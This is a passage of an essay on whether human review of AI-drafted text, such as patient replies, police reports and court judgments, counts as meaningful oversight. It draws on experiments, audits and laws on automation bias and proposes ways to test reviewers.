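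In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The sources were a useful guide to whether the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians thought that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. When the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did. All of them had recorded their own judgment first, so recording a judgment first doesn't protect a reviewer from misleading evidence.

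The experiment doesn't prove that the sources caused these mistakes, because every physician saw them. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Randomly showing the same answers with or without sources would show whether the sources caused the mistakes.

Links are also less useful when a draft says something is normal or absent. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes a system that would link important statements in a radiology report to measurements or places on the scan. The paper acknowledges that a normal finding may have no particular place to link to, and it reports no results from patients.

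### Marks and gaps

Software can also highlight the statements that are most likely to be wrong. One method has the model answer the same question several times and highlights the claims that vary. But a model may repeat the same invention every time, and *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to score the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that such inventions then look the most certain. It also warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unhighlighted text. Similarly, the British breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. Omissions are even harder to flag, because there are no words to highlight.

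*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate kind of highlighting. Its system ranks the doubtful passages in a long AI answer, explains each doubt and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people checked AI text with this system and with a version that had plain confidence marks, when they could not check everything. They checked more efficiently with the fuller system and found the work less demanding. Both versions had marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether either is better than unmarked text.

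A third option is to leave gaps in the draft where the model lacks information, as Axon's police-report program does with brackets. In a reply to a patient, the software could offer questions and leave the diagnosis blank. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* found weaknesses in how 52 of 139 AI replies to general messages gathered information, which is a reason to try this. Such a draft would save the doctor less typing, but she couldn't send it without deciding on a diagnosis. To test this proposal, an experiment would need to compare these drafts with finished ones.

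The software could also judge urgency separately from writing the reply. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that does both and was run on 6,941 patient messages. The run tested whether the system worked technically, not whether its urgency flags were right. If the flag is "urgent" but the timing in the draft is "next week", the contradiction could make a doctor stop and think. If the model misreads the message both times, the doctor may get no such warning.

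### Questions for the reviewer

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests on drafted text, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people from various occupations five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. In three tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback on the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

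People who answered the questions about assumptions did significantly better than those who got the what-if questions, but not significantly better than the control group, even though the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance according to the paper's abstract. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions seemed to cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half.

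That analysis may contain a mistake, because it also shows people giving more accurate feedback on drafts with errors, while the raw results show the opposite. If the researchers accidentally reversed the outcome, the questions about assumptions helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions to a reviewer's work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, which found that similar strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis.

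A checklist is more specific than a general request to think, because an item such as "Does the reply say when to call an ambulance?" directs the doctor to something that may be missing. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* is a protocol for an observational study in which doctors check each AI-written discharge document for seven kinds of error, including missing warnings. The study has no results yet, and because it is observational, it should show which errors doctors record but not whether the list helps them notice more.

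A checklist also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. A seven-item checklist, at ten seconds per item, would add about a quarter to that. Doctors who rarely find errors may start ticking the boxes without checking the note.

### A second AI

An AI checker could read every draft before the doctor does and list possible errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Different models tended to catch different errors, so a clinic could catch more by using several. The first planted errors were too easy for the models. The harder ones included deleted information as well as inserted mistakes, so omissions may be hard for AI checkers to notice too.

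AI checkers seldom raise the concerns that human reviewers raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files in which programmers give coding agents their standing instructions. Three AI reviewers independently raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. About a quarter of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. The scoring was strict, and an AI comment can be useful even if no person made the same point. Still, deciding whether an instruction belongs in a file takes judgment, as does deciding whether a reply about a strained calf addresses the right problem.

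A checker may also share the drafting model's mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on similar data converge on the same plausible but wrong answers, and that a model reviewing its own work can repeat its original errors. The planted errors in the psychology papers can't rule this out, because they weren't made by a model while drafting. A clinic could reduce the risk by using a different company's model and having it assess the patient's message before it reads the draft. Everett and colleagues found that a doctor's answer sways an AI, so a draft might sway the checker too.

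False alarms are another problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which AI critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. In a clinic, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and a checker flags 7 of these and 5% of the sound drafts. The doctor gets about 57 warnings, about 50 of them false, and may soon start dismissing them.

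An AI's report can change what reviewers look for even before they see it. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, considers academic journals that have an AI assess a manuscript. A journal might withhold the AI's report until the human reviewers have submitted their own, to keep their judgments independent. But Gans points out that reviewers who know which issues the report will cover may investigate other things instead.

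This division of labour can make sense, but only if the AI is good at its part. Suppose a doctor working alone notices 50% of missing warnings, and the AI checker notices 40%. If both look and their misses are independent, together they catch 70%. If she leaves missing warnings to the checker, it catches only 40%, fewer than she caught alone. She would have more time to look for other errors, which might or might not make up for the warnings missed.

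Gans also argues that when a manuscript has two reviewers, giving the AI's report to only one of them may work better than giving it to both or neither. The reviewer without it can then notice things that the report and the other reviewer both missed. A journal could test this without knowing how good each manuscript was, by randomly varying who gets the report and comparing how much the reviewers disagree.

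### Audits and planted errors at work

A clinic can also examine a random sample of messages after doctors have sent them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their research. The companies would record whether a person had reviewed each piece of work, how serious any defects were and how long it took to discover them.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of hospital quality measures in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between an AI and human staff. So the clinic would need a third person to settle disagreements. Auditors should also read the patient's message before the draft reply, or the draft's framing may mislead them as well.

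Serious errors are rare, so an audit needs a large sample. If 1% of sent messages contain a serious error, a random sample of 200 will include two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none.

Planting errors in real work gives an answer sooner, because the clinic knows where the errors are. Researchers did this by slipping mammograms into a hospital's ordinary screening work. With draft replies, the software would have to intercept any faulty message the doctor approved and show her the correct draft instead. Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank doctors. If a doctor misses 13 of them, her miss rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

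Planted errors might also keep doctors alert by making errors less rare, but it is unclear how many would be needed. In the breast-screening experiment, radiologists missed far fewer cancers when half of the patients had cancer, but no clinic could plant errors in half of its drafts.

Telling doctors what they missed may help more. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they got immediate feedback, but they were also paid for correct answers, so either could explain the improvement. The effect of feedback might also wear off quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a visible failure made programmers warier, but a single correct task seemed to undo this. No trial appears to have tested audits, planted errors or feedback as a routine way to manage people who review AI drafts.

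### Ten seconds for Mr Ellis

Suppose Mr Ellis's clinic makes two changes. The software now hides each draft until the doctor has decided how soon she needs to see the patient, and it links every statement in the draft to its source.

The doctor reads about the swollen calf and the recent operation and chooses "today". The draft then appears with "next week", which contradicts the decision she has already made, so she is less likely to settle for "in the next day or two". She also has a reason to doubt the rest of the draft, because an ordinary strain would not need a same-day appointment.

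The choice might take her ten seconds. Working from drafts saved the cataract surgeons an average of 24 seconds per answer. If she saves as much, the choice would take up about 40% of the time saved, or most of it if she needs 20 seconds to think.

The ultrasound link opens a two-year-old report on the other leg, so she can delete the false sentence within seconds. But "you've strained your calf" links to the message in which Mr Ellis says he thinks he pulled a muscle, so the source matches the sentence even though the diagnosis is wrong. The warning about breathlessness is missing from the draft, so it has no link for her to check.

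Having a reviewer choose how soon a patient should be seen before she reads the AI draft helps her catch a missed blood clot only if she thinks of a clot. If she is tired and chooses "next week", a draft that matches her choice may leave her more confident than if she had never been asked. A checklist question about swelling in one leg after surgery would help her more. The clinic could show that question, and hide the draft until she chooses, only for messages that mention an operation, swelling or chest pain. If 4 of her 40 daily messages do, the ten-second choice takes 40 seconds a day instead of nearly seven minutes, but the software has to pick the right four.

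## When does human review of a draft count as meaningful oversight?

Suppose the clinic's precautions fail. The doctor reads the draft, changes "next week" to "in the next day or two" and sends Mr Ellis the rest unchanged. A licensed professional has reviewed the message, edited it and taken responsibility for it, but it still contains the most dangerous mistake. This would be adequate under some rules, which require only that a review takes place. Others also set conditions for the reviewer or the software, but none of the main rules limits how many errors a reviewer may miss.

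### Read and reviewed

In California, a clinic would not have to tell Mr Ellis that an AI wrote most of the message. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. But neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The law doesn't define "reviewed". In Biro and colleagues' experiment, each planted error got past most of the doctors, yet all of them would have met this standard.

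The exemption is reasonable if review is reliable, because the message is then really the doctor's own. Otherwise, the patient loses a warning that might have made him ask whether anyone had thought about his operation. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp.

California requires police officers who use AI for a report to sign a statement that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true, according to the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage the program drew on. Departments had until 1 January 2026 to adopt a policy with these requirements, according to LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements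 for AI-assisted police reports*.

A signed report can still be inaccurate. If the officer overlooks a detail the AI invented, signing the report makes that detail his own statement. His review can be checked afterwards by comparing the stored draft with the footage and the final report, but the law doesn't require anyone to do this.

The main national guidance on AI for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association published in July 2024. It interprets the association's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the versions their states adopt. Under the opinion, lawyers have to understand a tool's limits and verify its output, but how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves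 and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read every contract herself.

This is a sensible way to save time, and it relies on evidence, whereas the patient-message law relies on a doctor's word. But the lawyer has tested only how often the tool makes mistakes, and she hasn't tested how often she notices them. If the next contract contains an unusual clause that the tool leaves out, her earlier test won't help her find it.

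### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every automated recommendation.

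The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. OQ, a woman applying for a loan, was refused after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

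By the same reasoning, a professional who nearly always follows an AI draft might not be the one making the decision. But the comparison with a credit score is imperfect, and the rate of agreement is poor evidence by itself. If 98% of drafts are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. Under earlier guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision could count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the AI and also couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

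The UK has since adopted a similar test in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but under it ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify.

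The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance released for consultation in March, is more specific. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the training to understand the system's limits, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. She has to review every decision before it takes effect, not just make occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record what she did.

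An organisation whose reviewers fail this test may still comply with the law if it treats the decision as automated, tells the person about it, and lets them challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. But it can use health data in a significant automated decision only under narrow conditions, such as with the patient's explicit consent. If Mr Ellis's clinic were in Britain and a doctor approved the reply without thinking about it, the delay in seeing him might count as an automated decision, and possibly an unlawful one.

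Organisations can be wrong about whether their own reviews are meaningful. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed the software only supported their hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it was making those decisions. In the ICO's case study, a manager who has been trained to review every score looks properly at the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked the button herself.

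A doctor could treat drafts the same way, reading carefully when a message looks serious and glancing at the rest. She would probably only glance at the draft for Mr Ellis, who mentioned a pulled muscle and asked about ibuprofen. Her review could then be meaningful on average but not for him.

### "Effectively overseen"

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that review be effective. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, understand the system's limits, and ignore or reverse what it produces. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to give these people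 the competence, training, authority and support they need.

None of this applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Even then, the high-risk rules probably won't cover many drafting tools. The high-risk list includes AI that helps courts interpret the law, but not ordinary tools for completing code or answering customers. A program that drafts replies to patients might qualify if regulators treat it as a medical device.

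Where Article 14 applies, it will require providers to make good oversight possible, but that doesn't guarantee it happens. Knowing about automation bias may also do little to prevent it, just as a warning did not protect participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and that testing for either will be complex.

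A more concrete provision applies when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. They may make some of the same mistakes because both start from the same AI match, but this is still a stronger safeguard than asking one person to be careful.

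### Fewer errors, weaker review

Most people would judge a review system by how many errors get through, but this can be misleading. Let *d* be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, *m* the reviewer's miss rate, and *a* the share of sound drafts that she spoils by adding a serious error. Then

errors left after review = *dm* + (1 − *d*)*a*

errors caught = *d*(1 − *m*)

Suppose the reviewer never spoils a sound draft, so *a* is 0. At first, 8% of drafts contain a serious error, and she misses half of these errors. Of every 1,000 messages, 40 go out with a serious error and she corrects another 40. Then the clinic buys better software. Only 2% of drafts now contain a serious error, but she has come to trust the drafts and misses 90% of the errors. Of every 1,000 messages, 18 now go out with a serious error and she corrects 2.

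Patients are safer because errors have fallen by more than half, but almost all of the improvement comes from the software. If the clinic stopped reviewing drafts, the error rate would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. A manager who looked only at complaints might conclude that the doctors were reviewing better than ever.

The weakness becomes dangerous if the drafts get worse again. Suppose an update makes the software unreliable for patients who have recently had surgery, and *d* returns to 8%. If the reviewer still misses 90% of errors, 7.2 of every 100 messages will go out with an error, compared with 4 when she was more careful. She may become warier as she finds more mistakes, but she has few chances to notice the change, because at 40 drafts a day she catches an error about every three working days instead of about every 12.

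Better drafts also leave less room for bad edits. Review reduces errors only if

*d*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *d*)*a*

The reviewer could spoil up to 4.3% of the old software's sound drafts before she did more harm than good, but only 0.2% of the new software's, or about one in 490. Reviewers sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, as the trainee radiologists did when they corrected forms that an AI had filled in.

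Review with a miss rate of 90% may still be worth having if the reviewer catches the worst errors. Among 100,000 drafts from the new software, 2,000 would contain a serious error and she would catch 200. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 could kill a patient, and she catches 18 of those. Her overall miss rate would still be 90%, but she might be preventing more deaths than any other safeguard in the clinic.

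There is little evidence that reviewers are this selective. The Boston oncologists made heavier edits to the drafts they judged more harmful, but most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed the child's ketoacidosis, which could have been fatal.

### Does a review requirement excuse a bad tool?

If review catches little, requiring it may do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still reassure the public, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a tool's faults to the person who was supposed to catch them.

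Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising alternative to the EU's approach.

Green wrote about government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where the person affected can't go elsewhere and the right answer may remain unknown for years. Errors in a draft letter or code are often easier to recognise. But part of Green's argument also applies to drafts. California's patient-message law lets the warning label be dropped if a doctor reviews the message, without requiring evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

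The argument is weaker if organisations would use the tools anyway. Without a review requirement, a clinic might reject an unreliable drafting tool, or it might let the tool answer patients directly. In the second case, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten is better than no reviewer. Green's proposal addresses this by requiring approval before anyone uses the tool, but an agency could then spend a year proving that the tool is safe while its staff keep making worse mistakes by hand.

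### Who gets the blame

A review requirement also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was still open.

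Mr Ellis's doctor could end up in the same position. The clinic chose the software, placed the draft beside the message and gave her forty messages to answer. If Mr Ellis dies, her name will be on the reply, and the clinic can point out that she was free to change every word.

Mr Ellis's doctor did have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had the patient's message in front of her, knew what it could mean and could have deleted the draft. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could realistically have checked. A lawyer who files an invented case deserves most of the blame, because a one- or two-minute search would have exposed the mistake. The doctor who speaks no Spanish, and whose note repeats an interpreter's error, deserves almost none. Mr Ellis's doctor is somewhere in between, and how much time she had would matter.

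The best argument for keeping a responsible professional is that the fear of blame makes people careful. A doctor can lose her licence and a lawyer can face sanctions, but neither threat applies to a language model. Some experimental evidence supports this argument. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who has to justify her decisions may check evidence she would otherwise skip.

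But responsibility deters mistakes only if the people who make them face the consequences. A lawyer's opponent may expose an invented case within weeks, but a doctor may never hear that a patient whose clot she missed went to another hospital, and a programmer may have changed jobs before anyone exploits a flaw in her database query. Fear can also lead professionals to protect themselves instead of improving their work, as when a doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" in case she is sued.

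The second part of the defence is that a professional can stop a rare disaster that nobody planned for. She may know that the patient's father died of a clot, or that a client will never accept a certain clause, and the software may not have that information. A test with ordinary errors wouldn't measure this ability, so a high miss rate doesn't prove that she lacks it. Proving that she has it is equally hard, so an organisation that relies on it should at least keep a record of the disasters its reviewers have prevented.

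### Court staff without AI

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, describes human review without AI as falling short of the careful, unhurried review that critics sometimes compare AI drafts with. When somebody doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can issue a *default judgment* for the company that is suing. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim meets the legal requirements.

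The researchers audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted such a judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. In 37, they found errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment. In 4 cases the court should have reduced the sum, and in another 4 it should not have granted a judgment at all, for example because the legal deadline for suing had passed. In a second sample of 100 requests for judgments, 6 had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. The court rejected none of the 100 requests on any of the grounds the researchers checked.

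The court's miss rate for those six was therefore 100%, though with only six cases, the result is compatible with a true miss rate as low as 54%. The staff's misses were not caused by an AI draft making them less careful. They had to check about a dozen requirements in files that averaged 55 pages, sometimes in as little as four minutes, or about four seconds a page. A court official had reviewed and approved every judgment in the first sample, yet some contained serious mistakes.

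Law students with more time did much better. After 80 minutes of training, 66 students reviewed similar cases with a checklist and up to 10 minutes per case. Students without AI rejected 79% of the cases with a major defect, compared with 86% for students whose AI assistant cited the passages it relied on. The students knew they were in a study, and nobody's wages depended on their decisions, but the comparison suggests the court's main problem was working conditions rather than a lack of legal talent.

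The students also wrongly found major defects in some sound cases, in 19% of them without AI and 9% with it. If 6% of requests have a major defect, the formula gives these results:

| | Bad claims accepted, per 100 requests | Sound claims rejected, per 100 requests | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Students without AI | 1.3 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Students with AI | 0.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 |

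The total number of errors is a poor measure of review because the two kinds of error do different harm. A company whose sound claim is rejected may have to file again, while a person who loses to a bad claim may lose part of her wages. A court that approved every claim would make the fewest errors in total. But once harm is counted, the students without AI do better than automatic approval if accepting a bad claim is at least 3.8 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. The students with AI do better if it is at least 1.6 times as harmful. An organisation therefore has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can say whether review helps.

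These figures are rough because few cases had major defects. The figures also depend on the judgments of student annotators, who agreed only moderately on some points, including whether the company had sued in time (kappa = 0.56).

The audit weakens the case against AI drafts, because it would be unfair to reject them over the half of errors that reviewers miss if people working without AI miss just as many. It also gives less reason to rely on a signature, whether or not AI was used.

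### Testing whether a review is meaningful

*Meaningful oversight* is review by someone who has the knowledge, time, information and authority to change the outcome and who does change it when it is wrong. The regulators' criteria mostly cover the reviewer's ability to change the outcome, but an organisation can test every part of the definition.

| What the reviewer needs | How to test whether she has it |
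|---|---|
| Knowledge | Give her similar cases without a draft and see whether she recognises the problem. |
| Time | Give some reviewers, chosen at random, half the usual number of drafts. If they miss far fewer errors, the normal workload is too heavy. |
| Information | Let experts search for the same errors with no time limit, using only what the reviewer can see. If they can't find an error, she probably couldn't have either. |
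| Authority | Record what happens when reviewers reject a draft, including how often managers overrule them and whether the delay counts against them. |

These tests help to explain why review fails. To find out whether it fails, the organisation has to know how the reviewer treats drafts with serious errors and how she treats sound ones. A simple measure is

(1 − *m*) − *a*

This score is the share of faulty drafts a reviewer corrects minus the share of sound drafts she spoils. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who approves everything scores 0, because both shares are 0. In a task like the court's, where the reviewer can only accept or reject, a reviewer who rejects everything also scores 0, and one who decides by tossing a coin scores 0 on average. The students scored 0.60 without AI and 0.77 with it.

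Unlike the number of errors that get through, this score doesn't automatically improve when the software does. In the example of the two drafting tools, the reviewer's score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the messages get better. The clinic could see from the drop that it was now relying almost entirely on the software.

No single pass mark would suit every kind of work. A support centre might accept a score of 0.3 for drafts about delivery dates, while a clinic would want a score close to 1 for drafts about life-threatening symptoms. The organisation should set the standard before the test, so that it can't choose one to suit the result. It doesn't need a huge sample to detect a bad failure or confirm a good result. If reviewers correct all of 14 planted errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below 20%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below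 5%, they would have to correct all of 59 planted errors.

The kinds of errors in the test matter as much as the number. A test with only false sentences would overstate how well doctors review, because it wouldn't check whether they notice missing warnings or drafts about the wrong problem. The clinic should also plant some errors in messages that look routine. The hiring managers in the UK regulator's case study might have passed a test that used only green candidates.

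A clinic that fails the test should either change the conditions and test again or stop counting the doctor's review as a safeguard. In the second case, it should use the drafts only if it would be willing to send them unreviewed. This keeps the most useful part of Green's proposal, because the clinic can no longer defend an unreliable tool by pointing to a doctor who rarely catches its mistakes. It might still want her to read the drafts to catch a rare disastrous error, but it would have to justify the tool by the quality of the drafts.

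The result should also affect who is blamed. Suppose doctors at Mr Ellis's clinic recognise a possible clot when they answer similar messages without a draft. Suppose also that those who review twenty drafts a day usually correct the advice about the strained calf, while those who review forty usually don't. His doctor would still have made a mistake, but the clinic would share the responsibility because it had evidence that forty was too many.

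Even if the result is good, the clinic would also have to repeat the test after a major software update and whenever the workload rose, because a reviewer who checked drafts carefully last year may have since stopped checking them.
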